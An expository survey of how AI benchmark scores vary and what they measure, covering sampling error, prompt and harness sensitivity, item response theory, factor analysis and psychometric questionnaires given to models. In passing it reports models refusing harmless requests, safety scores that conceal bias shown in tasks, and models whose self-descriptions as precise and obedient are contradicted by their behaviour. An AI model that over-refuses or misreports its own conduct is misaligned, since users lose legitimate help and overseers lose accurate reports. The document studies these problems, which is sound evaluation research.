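The choice of benchmark can affect safety scores more than any other factor. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), about 59 percent of the variance came from models doing relatively well on one safety benchmark and relatively badly on another. Estimates of how well an overall safety ranking would generalize were all below 0.70, with intervals that included zero. These analyses covered only five or six models, so they can't rule out a general safety factor, but they give little support for a single safety score.

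### Sampling error and paired comparison

Even a perfectly consistent model will score differently on a different sample of items. If a model gets 80 percent of 500 randomly drawn items right, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.80\times0.20}{500}}\approx0.018,$$

or 1.8 percentage points. A second model that gets 83 percent has a standard error of 1.7 points. If the two took separate random samples of items, the standard error of the difference would be $\sqrt{1.8^2+1.7^2}\approx2.5$ points, which puts the second model about 1.2 standard errors ahead.

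But models usually answer the same items, and they tend to find the same ones hard. Suppose the results are as follows.

| | Second model right | Second model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First model right | 385 items | 15 items |
| First model wrong | 30 items | 70 items |

The item scores correlate at about 0.7. The 455 items on which the models have the same result say nothing about which is better, so the comparison rests on the other 45, which split 30 to 15. With a correlation of $r$, the standard error of the difference is

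$$\sqrt{SE_1^2+SE_2^2-2r\,SE_1SE_2}\approx1.3\text{ points},$$

and the second model is now about 2.2 standard errors ahead. If the two were equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would turn up in about 3 percent of samples. The comparison that ignored the pairing would have put that chance at about 22 percent.

The paired result is fairly good evidence that the second model would do better on more items from the same source, under the same conditions, though its advantage could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 5.6 points. If a team tried twenty models and reported only the best comparison, a difference of 2.2 standard errors would be much weaker evidence. The calculation also does not cover other wordings or scoring rules, or show that the second model is better at the ability the benchmark is named after.

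*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of error in model scores. One arises because a test includes only a sample of questions, and the other because a model may answer the same question differently next time. Repeated runs reduce only the second kind. When the second kind is larger, researchers can detect differences several times smaller by averaging over runs and then comparing models question by question.

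### How far scores move in practice

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured the effect of chance by running coding agents ten times on the same 500 software problems, using three models in four set-ups each, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, so an agent that seems 2 or 3 points better after one run may just have been lucky. Setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero did not help, partly because of rounding and the way servers process requests together. One agent solved 34.4 percent of the problems on an average attempt. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9 percent at least once but only 15.5 percent every time. Few papers let a reader judge this noise. In Anand's audit of 628 papers, fewer than a quarter stated whether the researchers had run their evaluation more than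 once.

Answer format can have a much larger effect. Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, gave 12 open models the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions in 26 ordinary set-ups. The model that ranked first in the standard set-up scored from 31 to 89 percent depending on the set-up. Four models ranked first at least once, but two of them did so in only one set-up each, by one and three questions. Labeling the options with digits instead of letters was enough to change which of the other two ranked first.

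The scoring method changed the scores more than the order of the options or the wording of the prompt did. Some evaluation software scores the answer a model writes, and some scores the option to which the model assigns the highest probability. Only two of the 26 set-ups used probabilities, but they produced much of this effect, so the scores would vary less for someone who excluded them because they consider that method unsuitable for chatbots. The models were also fairly small, with at most 70 billion parameters.

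Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Flaw or Artifact?* that rigid scoring causes much of models' apparent sensitivity to prompts. They tried 12 prompt templates on a benchmark of science questions. The accuracy of the model Gemma-2 had a standard deviation of 28 points across templates when software scored it by answer probabilities, but only half a point when a model judge read its written answers. With the judge, the average correlation between model rankings under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. A careful rule-based checker for mathematics answers was about as stable as the judge, so a team can often fix this problem without one.

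Better scoring does not remove all the sensitivity. Hua and colleagues changed the instructions around each question, whereas *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) reworded the questions, about 20 times each on average. Many results still changed, even with a model judge. Phi-4 scored 93.4 percent on the original wording of 500 grade-school mathematics problems. It solved 99.2 percent in at least one wording, but only 38.2 percent in every wording.

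The last figure is compatible with a high average score for Phi-4, and is not the score it would get on a badly worded test. A model with an independent 95 percent chance of solving each of 20 wordings of a problem would average 95 percent, but would solve all 20 wordings for only 36 percent of problems. Phi-4's result does show that a correct answer to one wording is weak evidence that the model can solve the problem however it is worded.

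*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) included two commercial models that were near the frontier in late 2025. Typos, odd spacing and similar changes to words lowered the average score of Claude Opus 4.5 by up to 6.5 points and that of GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, by up to 9.3. Paraphrasing lowered Claude's score by only 0.4 points but GPT-5's by 5.7. Among six open models, a single change of this sort altered the ranking in 63 percent of cases. Each test ran once, so some of these shifts are probably due to chance.

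Changes in rank can also exaggerate small changes in score. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, changing the prompt typically shifted a model's overall score by about 14 percent of the gap between the best and worst of 15 models. Some models still moved by up to seven places because many in the middle had nearly the same score, but the strong and weak models stayed clearly apart.

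A test of an agent also tests the software around the model, which controls which files the model sees, how it uses tools and when it stops. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 percent on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, with one standard program and 55.4 percent with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool. Both scores can be correct because they measure different combinations of model and software. A team choosing between models should test them with the same software, while a team choosing a finished product should test each model with the software it will use.

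Two benchmarks for the same skill can also rank models differently. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) compared two cybersecurity benchmarks that both test how well models rate the severity of software flaws. Their rankings of the same ten models had a correlation of only 0.29. The benchmarks extract and score answers by different rules, so the difference may have little to do with the models' knowledge of security.

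### Errors in a chain of automated stages

In many agent evaluations, one model writes the tasks, another plays the customer and a third judges the result. *Measurement Without Validity* proposes that the validity of the whole chain is at most the product of the validities of its stages:

$$V_{\text{total}}\le V_1\times V_2\times V_3.$$

If the three stages preserve 70, 80 and 75 percent of what the test should measure, together they preserve only 42 percent ($0.70\times0.80\times0.75=0.42$), even though each stage looks acceptable on its own.

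Multiplication is correct in some cases. Suppose an agent's results with simulated customers correlate 0.80 with its results with real ones, and the judge's scores correlate 0.75 with the simulated results. If the judge's errors are unrelated to the simulator's, the judge's scores will correlate $0.80\times0.75=0.60$ with the real results. But the formula multiplies the overlap between the tasks in the test and an ideal set of tasks, the agreement between simulated and real outcomes, and the agreement between raters. These are not all correlations, so it is unclear what their product measures.

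The formula also assumes that the stages fail independently. If one company's models do all three jobs, they may share a blind spot, and the paper warns that estimates borrowed from other evaluations would then be too optimistic. Errors can also offset each other. For example, a simulated customer that makes the task too easy and a judge that is too strict might together produce roughly the right average. The paper calls its formula a conceptual bound, not a theorem, so 0.42 is better treated as a warning than as an upper limit.

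The paper does not calculate a total for any real benchmark, because most of the benchmarks it examines use a fixed rule as the judge, so there is no second rater to compare it with. Even the first two figures are rough. The task validity of 0.62 used for the retail tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, comes from the benchmark's airline tasks, 38 percent of which an agent could pass by doing nothing.

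The evidence about single stages is more useful. In a study of τ-bench that the paper cites, agents' success rates differed by up to 9 points depending on which model played the customer. The gap between simulated and real results was 11.7 percent for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 percent for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A team can reduce such errors by checking its simulator against real customers from each group, whether or not the losses multiply.

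### Stable but wrong

Repeating a test reveals only the errors that change between repetitions. In classical test theory, an error that shifts the score the same way every time becomes part of the "true" score, which is why the filter that counted slurs could be perfectly reliable. *Measurement Without Validity* gives the example of a program that marks an answer about the capital of France as correct if it contains the word "Paris". The program would accept "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" every time.

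This also happens with real benchmarks. With one of Hua and colleagues' templates, Gemma-2's accuracy was 25 percent when scored by probabilities, about the same as guessing among four options. The set-up had no deliberate randomness, so a rerun would probably have given almost the same figure. Gemma-2's average accuracy was 90 percent when a judge read its written answers.

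## What score patterns across many models reveal

Comparing many models' results can expose an item with a wrong answer key, which rerunning the test can't do. If the strongest models miss an item as often as the weakest, something is probably wrong with it. Item response theory quantifies this comparison, and related methods use the same patterns to estimate how many abilities a set of benchmarks measures.

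### Difficulty and discrimination

In the common two-parameter version of the theory, the probability that a model answers an item correctly is

$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's *ability* and $b$ is the item's *difficulty*, measured on the same scale. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. The item's *discrimination*, $a$, is how sharply that chance rises around this point as ability increases. Analysts usually set the scale so that ability has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across models.

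Take two items that both have a difficulty of 1.

| Model's ability | Chance of success if a = 2 | Chance of success if a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.62 |

On the item with $a=2$, a model with an ability of 2 is more than seven times as likely to succeed as a model with an ability of 0, so a correct answer is good evidence of high ability. On the other item it is only about 1.6 times as likely. The usual measure of an item's worth is its *information*,

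$$I(\theta)=a^2P(1-P).$$

For a model with an ability of 1, the first item provides 1.0 units of information and the second 0.0625, so replacing one item of the first kind would take 16 of the second. The standard error of an ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. Twenty-five items like the first would give a standard error of about 0.2, compared with 0.8 for twenty-five like the second.

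How much information an item provides also depends on the ability of the model being tested. A model with an ability of −2 would almost always fail the first item, which would then provide only 0.01 units of information, compared with 0.04 from the second.

Software estimates the models' abilities and the item parameters together, from a table of which models answered which items correctly. The simpler Rasch version gives every item the same discrimination, so if all models take the same items, their ranking depends only on how many they get right. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation*, found that Rasch abilities on a dataset of online comments had a correlation of 0.99 with average scores and ranked the models identically. The Rasch version can help a team choose items, but it won't reorder a complete leaderboard. The two-parameter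 version can reorder one because it gives more weight to items that discriminate sharply. The extra parameter seems worth having, since Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, found that discrimination varied about tenfold within each of eight safety benchmarks.

### Choosing items for each model

An adaptive test gives harder items to test takers who do well and easier ones to those who struggle. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) built one for models still in training. They first fitted the two-parameter formula to the answers of 102 models, separately for each of six benchmarks. When a new model is tested, their software estimates the model's ability after each answer and picks the item that is most informative at that ability. The test stops after a set number of items or once the estimate is precise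 enough.

The researchers tested the method, called Fluid Benchmarking, on six models at 61 to 94 points in each model's training. One measure was rank error, the distance between a model's actual rank on a second benchmark for the same ability and the rank predicted from the first. Another was how much the score fluctuated from one point to the next, and lower values are better for both measures.

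| Method | Rank error, 10 items | Fluctuation, 10 items | Rank error, 500 items | Fluctuation, 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, share correct | 20.0 | 29.0 | 9.1 | 10.2 |
| Random items, estimated ability | 14.1 | 18.2 | 8.4 | 10.9 |
| Chosen items, estimated ability | 10.1 | 10.7 | 8.3 | 4.9 |

Choosing 500 items adaptively rather than randomly hardly improved the predicted ranks but more than halved the fluctuation. Fifty adaptively chosen items did better on both measures than ordinary accuracy on the full benchmarks. The method also avoided items with wrong answer keys, which tend to be poor at separating strong models from weak ones. On average, a random test of 100 questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, contained 0.75 mislabeled questions, while an adaptive test of the same length contained 0.01.

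The method is limited by the models used to estimate its item parameters. If none of the 102 models solved an item, the formula gives it the same maximum difficulty as every other unsolved item. A much stronger model would soon reach those items, and the test could no longer measure it precisely. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend refitting the parameters regularly with new models.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues cut the cost of running three safety benchmarks by 97 to 99 percent by estimating scores from about ten chosen items each. Their errors were 18 to 34 percent lower than those from ten random items. The advantage over random selection shrank as the tests got longer, and with 50 items random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks in the study. They also point out that a short test only reproduces the full benchmark's score. If the full benchmark doesn't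 predict safe behavior in real use, the short test won't either.

### Whole benchmarks on one scale

Many developers publish only average scores, not the answers to single items. The research group Epoch AI therefore bases its Epoch Capabilities Index on a formula for whole benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, predict the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

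$$\text{score}(m,b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}},$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ a slope that depends on how widely the difficulty of its tasks varies.

The formula can compare models that took different sets of tests. Suppose an old model took an easy benchmark and a medium one, and a new model took the medium one and a hard one. Their scores on the medium benchmark link the easy benchmark to the hard one. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

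The scale's zero point is arbitrarily set at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense, and the public index uses different numbering. On this scale, GPT-4o has a capability of 1.77 and GPT-5, at its high setting, has 2.65. For an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the formula would predict scores of 33 percent for GPT-4o and 88 percent for GPT-5.

A single number explained models' scores fairly well, accounting for 71 percent of the variation on average for benchmarks with more than 25 results. The median for individual benchmarks was 62 percent. The number also explained 85 percent of the variation in models' *time horizons*, which are estimates of how long a task a model can complete, measured in human working time.

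However, the prediction errors varied by model family. Claude models did better than predicted on the programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Gemini models tended to do the opposite. Ho and colleagues cite Greg Burnham's analysis of nearly the same data, which found a second dimension he called "Claudiness", meaning strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics.

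Using average scores also makes the result depend on how people group questions into benchmarks. If someone split a benchmark into two similar halves, the formula would give its questions about twice the weight. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their collection probably leans toward mathematics and reasoning. The index is a good summary of progress on the kinds of tests Epoch collects, but a team that cares about something else, such as polite customer service, would need other evidence.

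### More than one ability

A single ability score can hide a decline on one benchmark. During training, the model Amber-6.7B got worse at TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. But when Hofmann and colleagues fitted one ability score to all six of their benchmarks, Amber's estimated ability rose, because the formula gave more weight to the TruthfulQA items that correlated with the other benchmarks.

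*Multidimensional* item response theory allows for several abilities. With two of them, the formula becomes

$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a_1\theta_1+a_2\theta_2-d)}},$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the item's discrimination for each ability and $d$ sets its overall difficulty. Imagine an item meant to test safety that has a discrimination of 1.5 for reasoning and 0.3 for safety, with $d=0$. A model that is average in both has a 50 percent chance of success. One standard deviation more of reasoning ability raises the chance to 82 percent, while the same improvement in safety raises it only to 57 percent.

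*BenchMIRT*, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in September 2026, looks for items like this. Ai2 fitted a multidimensional version to the results of 100 models on 16 benchmarks with more than 34,000 questions. Six benchmarks tested general reasoning and ten tested safety, but Ai2 did not give the software these labels. Two main dimensions emerged each time Ai2 ran the analysis, and it identified them as safety and general reasoning.

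Most benchmarks matched their labels, but some did not. Scores on BBQ, a test of social bias, tracked general reasoning much more closely than safety. In one BBQ question, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book an Uber. The model has to keep track of who is who and rely on evidence in the text rather than assumptions about age. A model that answers wrongly may be prejudiced against old people, or it may have failed to follow the text. A team that treats every wrong answer as prejudice could work on the wrong problem.

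WMDP tests for knowledge that could help someone misuse biology, chemistry or computer systems. Its scores also tracked reasoning more than safety, but in the opposite direction, so models that reasoned better scored lower. This happens because a model scores higher when it doesn't supply the dangerous knowledge, whether it refuses or doesn't know, so a weak model can look safe.

A single benchmark can also mix questions that measure different things. HarmBench tests whether models comply with harmful requests. Scores on its questions about phishing emails tracked safety, but scores on its copyright questions, such as a request for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World", tracked safety much less closely. WildJailbreak combines harmful prompts, where scores tracked safety, with harmless prompts that check for needless refusals, where scores tracked reasoning.

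Ai2 cautions that these results do not necessarily mean a benchmark is flawed or incomplete. This seems right for both BBQ and WMDP. Using evidence instead of a stereotype depends partly on reasoning, so a good test of bias could well require reasoning. A test of dangerous knowledge should also find more of it in models that know more. But averaging WMDP scores with refusal scores and calling the result safety is a problem.

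*Safetywashing* (2024) had made a similar point about whole benchmarks. It extracted a general capability component, which explained around 70 percent of chat models' performance, and measured how closely safety benchmarks correlated with that component and with the amount of computation used in training. If a safety benchmark closely tracks general capability, a developer can present any more capable model as a safer one. A low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good, since a test full of random noise would have one too. BenchMIRT improves on this method because it can find which questions cause the overlap.

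The number of safety dimensions found depends partly on which tests are analyzed. Ai2's collection included reasoning benchmarks, so the contrast between safety and reasoning stood out. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used only safety and truthfulness benchmarks. Across 134 models, one factor explained 47 percent of the variance and fitted poorly, while three factors explained 77 percent. *Safety Under Scaffolding* had too few models to rule out a general safety factor, but the results from these 134 models make one less likely.

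They named the first factor refusal strictness. Models that refused more of the harmful requests in HarmBench also refused more of the harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard, a test of excessive refusal. Averaging the two scores would hide this trade-off, and averaging several harmful-request tests with only one test of excessive refusal would give a high score to a model that refused nearly everything. The second factor, truthfulness, was almost unrelated to the first.

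The third factor, called contextual harm, is less convincing. It rests on only two benchmarks, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, which are the only two the study scored by searching replies for specific strings. The factor may therefore reflect the scoring method as much as it reflects harm. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that the factor names summarize patterns in the data and are not necessarily validated constructs, and that they cannot clearly decide between two dimensions and three.

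Multiple dimensions also make it harder to check a benchmark against others. Hofmann and colleagues could test whether one commonsense benchmark predicted ranks on another. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) argues that this check makes little sense for safety benchmarks, because they cover different kinds of harm rather than one shared ability.

### General ability or model size?

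Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, and psychologists and computer scientists explain this differently. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, reviews both approaches and tries to combine them.

Psychologists use *factor analysis*, which treats each score as a weighted sum of a few latent factors plus an error:

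$$x_i=L_{i1}f_1+L_{i2}f_2+\dots+e_i.$$

The weight $L_{ij}$, called a *loading*, measures how strongly factor $j$ affects score $i$. The *communal variance* is the part of the variation in scores that the factors explain.

As Kearns describes it, the first such study, by the cognitive scientist Ryan Burnell and colleagues, covered 29 models and found three correlated factors: comprehension, language modeling and reasoning. Comprehension was the largest, and it had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac later analyzed 591 models. They could not fit a theory of human cognitive abilities that has separate factors for skills such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but they found a general factor that affected every test and accounted for 65.6 percent of the variance. They called it artificial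 general ability, after the general factor that Spearman proposed for human intelligence.

*Scaling laws* predict a model's performance from its size or the computation used to train it. Yangjun Ruan and colleagues extended these laws with benchmark scores from 77 models. They reduced seven scores per model to three numbers by principal component analysis, a method that finds the combinations of scores that vary most. The first of these numbers explained about 80 percent of the variance in the scores. They then related the three numbers to training computation, separately for each family of models, and used them to predict performance on more complex tasks. Unlike factor analysis, principal component analysis has no separate error term, so a quirk of one benchmark's format can affect the estimate of ability.

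Kearns argues that both groups mistake size for ability. He analyzed the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles that includes detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. A standard factor analysis found one factor that explained 72 percent of the variance the tasks shared and rose with model size. In his alternative, the *structured capabilities model*, size influences several abilities, which in turn influence the scores, and the model allows for error. It also stretches the scale near guessing level and near 100 percent, where scores flatten out. With this model, the dominant factor disappeared, and Kearns concluded that it had been a stand-in for size.

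His own comparisons point to a different explanation.

| Analysis | Includes size | Stretches the scale | Largest shares of communal variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard factor analysis | No | No | 72%, 16% |
| Stretched scale only | No | Yes | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Structured capabilities model | Yes | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% |

Stretching the score scale was enough to break up the dominant general factor, and adding model size then changed almost nothing. Size is still useful information, because including it improved the analysis on two criteria that weigh fit against complexity. But the table does not show that the general factor merely reflected model size.

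Other results in the thesis suggest that model size doesn't fully explain the correlation between tasks. The average correlation was 0.64, and it was still 0.48 after Kearns removed the effect of size. Some of the remaining correlation may come from training data or better methods, since parameter count is only a rough guide to how much work went into a model. Ho and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability has been falling about sixfold a year, though their range runs from no change to a fiftyfold fall.

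Kearns also tested how well each approach predicts scores that were not used to fit it. He withheld one of the 19 tasks, estimated the models' abilities from the other 18, and used the lowest 80 percent of scores on the withheld task to learn how performance on it depended on those abilities. He then predicted the top 20 percent. He repeated the procedure for every task. The average squared error was 1.156 for his model, 1.473 for the method based on Ruan and colleagues' work, and 3.561 for model size alone.

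His model beat Ruan and colleagues' method on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant ($p=0.637$). If the two methods were equally good, his would win at least 12 about 18 percent of the time. About 70 percent of the gap in average error came from a single task, which lists what a person did during a day and asks when they could have done something else. All 19 tasks also come from the same multiple-choice benchmark, so the test shows little about how the methods would do on very different tasks. A clearer result is that both methods had much smaller errors than size alone, which would be surprising if their estimates of ability were only stand-ins for size.

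In a school with pupils aged 5 to 16, age would predict almost every test score, even though a vocabulary test doesn't measure age. A factor analysis of the whole school would find a strong general factor, much of it due to age. Among ten-year-olds alone, the general factor would be weaker, and it would be easier to see who was better at words and who at numbers. For the same reason, Kearns is right to worry about samples that mix tiny models with huge ones. A general factor from such a sample could easily obscure the differences in ability that matter when choosing between two models of similar strength.

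### Copies, small samples and rotated factors

Many models on public leaderboards are adjusted or merged versions of other models. Suppose that coding and sarcasm detection are uncorrelated across 50 unrelated models, and someone then uploads 50 near-copies of one model that is two standard deviations above average in both. The correlation across all 100 models is then about 0.67, and a factor analysis might attribute it to a common ability, although it comes from one successful model and its copies. Treating the copies as independent also makes the result look more certain than it is.

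Researchers have handled related models differently. Hofmann and colleagues excluded fine-tuned, merged and distilled models, and Ilić and Gignac cut 3,862 models to 591 by removing redundant ones. Kearns removed only models with missing results, so his sample of 4,395 contains less independent evidence than its size suggests.

Related models can also respond to particular items differently from other models. A check for *differential item functioning* compares groups of models that have the same estimated ability. If 80 percent of one developer's models pass an item and only 50 percent of another's equally able models do, the item is measuring something besides that ability. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) explains that an overall difference in safety between two developers' models would not count, because the check only compares results on an item among models of equal ability.

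Removing copies leaves fewer models, and in a small sample an item may happen to divide the models perfectly into strong ones that pass and weak ones that fail. The best-fitting discrimination for that item is then infinite. To test how much this matters, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and fitted the formula to each. The 25 AdvBench items with the highest discrimination in one half kept only 28 percent of it in the other. Adding *priors*, assumptions that pull extreme values toward ordinary ones, raised this to 68 percent. The number of factors is also uncertain in small samples. Burnell and colleagues had 34 tasks and only 29 models, and their analysis fell well short of the usual standards of fit.

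Even with unlimited data, factor analysis doesn't produce a unique set of factors. Analysts can *rotate* the factors, which means describing the same pattern with different axes, much as someone could turn the grid lines on a map without moving any of the places. Here are two such descriptions of four imaginary tests.

| Test | Language factor | Mathematics factor | General factor | Language-versus-mathematics factor |
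|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Vocabulary | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Algebra | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.71 | −0.42 |
| Geometry | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.71 | −0.42 |

The first two columns of loadings treat language and mathematics as separate abilities, each accounting for half of the communal variance. In the last two, a general ability accounts for 74 percent. Both pairs of columns imply exactly the same correlations between the tests, 0.68 within a subject and 0.32 between subjects, so no amount of data from these tests could show which pair is correct. A share such as Kearns's 72 percent therefore depends partly on the rotation, and can't by itself show whether models have a general ability.

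Rotation affects some conclusions more than others. BenchMIRT's axes can flip direction between runs, so a low number can mean more safety in one run and less in another, but this changes only the sign. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a rotation that lets factors correlate, which is sensible when nobody knows whether the abilities are independent. Their factors for refusal strictness and contextual harm correlated at 0.65. Forcing these factors to be independent would change the loadings and might lead an analyst to name the factors differently.

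Researchers can narrow the choice by deciding before the analysis which items belong to which factor, then testing whether that grouping predicts answers they withheld. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* compares such theory-based groupings with versions that have one to ten unnamed dimensions. Kearns also suggests altering the parts of a model that seem to produce an ability. If weakening the parts a model uses for arithmetic also made it worse at sarcasm, that would provide evidence of a shared ability beyond what correlations alone can offer.

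## Giving models tests made for people

Psychologists already have questionnaires for prejudice, personality and moral values that they have spent decades checking on people. Giving one to a model is much quicker than writing a new benchmark. But those checks relied on the assumptions that people's answers have some connection with their behavior, that test takers are separate individuals who differ from one another, and that someone who understands a question but gets it wrong usually lacks the ability it tests. These assumptions are usually true of people but may not be true of models.

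### Answers and behavior

Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2024), in *AI Psychometrics*, assume that models pick up something like psychological traits from the human-written text they learn from, and that these traits can influence what the models do in other tasks. If so, a short questionnaire could reveal a problem before customers encounter it.

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) tested this on 17 models, 15 of them open and two from Google's Gemini 2.5 series. They gave each model three established questionnaires, one item at a time, and repeated the procedure five times. The sexism questionnaire includes statements such as "Women are too easily offended," which the model rates on a six-point scale of agreement. For each questionnaire, the researchers also chose an ordinary task in which the same attitude might show.

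| Construct | Questionnaire | Matched task | What a high task score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism | Ambivalent Sexism Inventory, 22 items | Write 48 reference letters, half for "Kelly" and half for "Joseph" | The letters use more gender-stereotyped words |
| Racism | Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale, 8 items | Answer 200 requests for neighborhoods from white and Black users | White users get better-off neighborhoods |
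| Morality | Moral Foundations Questionnaire, 30 items | Give advice on 227 dilemmas | The advice favors a value such as care or respect for authority |

Before comparing answers with behavior, Jung and colleagues checked whether the answers were stable. Most models kept at least 75 percent of their answers when a question mark replaced the colon at the end of the prompt. Reversing the order of the answer options changed more answers. Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19 percent of its answers on the sexism questionnaire, and Gemma 3 1B kept none on the racism questionnaire, though all of its answers there had stayed the same when the punctuation changed. Gemma's answers may have depended more on an option's position in the list than on its meaning.

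Rewording the items seemed to do little harm, but the researchers judged it by a more lenient standard than reversing the answer options. They recruited 150 people in the United States to answer both versions, kept the 144 who passed the attention checks, and accepted a model's consistency unless it was an outlier compared with theirs. Most models passed, so their sensitivity to wording was not unusual by human standards. For the reversed options, the researchers required perfect consistency because earlier research suggests that order hardly affects people. On the sexism questionnaire, however, 11 of the 17 models changed more answers after the rewording than after the reversal. Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, kept 41 percent of its answers after the rewording and 76 percent after the reversal.

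The scores correlated across models much as they do across people. Models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (r = 0.47). Respect for authority correlated with benevolent sexism (0.43), the view that women are pure and need men's protection, and concern for fairness correlated negatively with hostile sexism (−0.37). Psychologists would normally count this as convergent validity. But with 17 models, the 95 percent confidence interval around 0.47 runs from roughly 0 to 0.77. The models also come from only five families, so they provide less evidence than 17 unrelated models would.

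The models' questionnaire scores did not track their behavior. After Jung and colleagues dropped one model that could not follow the task instructions, the correlations between questionnaires and tasks across the other 16 were weakly positive at best, and negative for sexism and racism. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score but wrote the most stereotyped reference letters, including one that praised a woman's "warm and generous spirit". Among people, by contrast, those with higher sexism scores tend to evaluate female job applicants more harshly. Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt statement about women triggers a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not. A company that relied on the questionnaire could therefore release a biased model without detecting the bias.

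The tasks also have weaknesses. The letter score counts words from published lists. The list of "communal" words, which writers stereotypically use for women, includes "her" and "him" but not "his", so a letter that mentions "her work" scores as more communal than an otherwise identical letter that mentions "his work".

The housing task depends on knowledge as well as prejudice, because a model can steer people by race only if it knows something about the neighborhoods. The gap between white and Black users was 0.01 for Gemma 3 1B, perhaps because such a small model knows little about Houston. For Qwen 2.5 it rose from 0.86 to 3.21 as the model grew from 7 to 72 billion parameters. The gap adds up seven indicators, such as income and unemployment, so 3.21 is an average of nearly half a standard deviation on each. Larger models in a family also tended to score lower on the racism questionnaire,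 possibly because they are better at recognizing a prejudiced statement. Size alone could therefore produce a negative correlation between the two tests. Asking each model to rank the neighborhoods by income would help show how much of the result is due to differences in knowledge.

These flaws make the negative correlations less convincing, but evidence that the questionnaires predict anything is still missing. Results from newer models give little reason for more confidence. In *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) had 22 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, rate themselves on 464 pairs of opposites such as "emotional" and "logical". They then compared these self-ratings with public ratings of 2,000 fictional characters. Data, the android in *Star Trek*, was among the closest matches for the closed-source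 models. But the researchers report that hallucinations undermine the models' claims to be precise, and that failures in agentic tasks contradict their claims to be obedient.

Obedience was also among the traits that developers mentioned most often in their documents about these models. Prama and colleagues conclude that the same training shapes both self-ratings and behavior, and that self-ratings should not be treated as neutral measurements of behavior. Even with a questionnaire written specially for models, self-reports differed from behavior across 25 models.

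### Why other studies were more favorable

In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues found that personality tests can be reliable and valid for some models. They tested 18 models on the "Big Five" traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. Each prompt included a short biography, such as that of a person who likes to remodel homes, and asked the model to answer as that person. The researchers combined 50 biographies with five ways of introducing each test item and five ways of presenting the possible answers, producing 1,250 profiles per model.

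The researchers then compared a 300-item personality test with a 44-item one across these profiles. Scores for the same trait on the two tests had an average correlation of 0.90 for GPT-4o and 0.00 for Llama 2 70B without instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests. In the larger tuned models, scores also correlated with eleven other questionnaires roughly as they do in people. For example, higher agreeableness scores went with lower aggression scores.

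This is good evidence that a capable model can play a character consistently across questionnaires. Serapio-García and colleagues also assigned personalities directly, with phrases such as "extremely talkative", and found that these affected the social media posts four of the models wrote. But the instruction shaped both the questionnaire answers and the posts. Similarly, an audience can tell whether an actor is playing a cruel character or a kind one without learning how kind the actor is. Jung and colleagues gave their models no character to play and studied which ones behaved worse.

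In another paper called *AI Psychometrics*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave a survey about Amazon's product recommendations once to each of 248 people and 500 times to each of four older models. The survey's 13 items ask how useful the recommendations are, how easy they are to use, and whether the respondent will keep buying from Amazon. To get varied answers from the models, the researchers began each run by filling in a random answer to a random item. The model then answered the remaining items in random order, with all the earlier answers in view.

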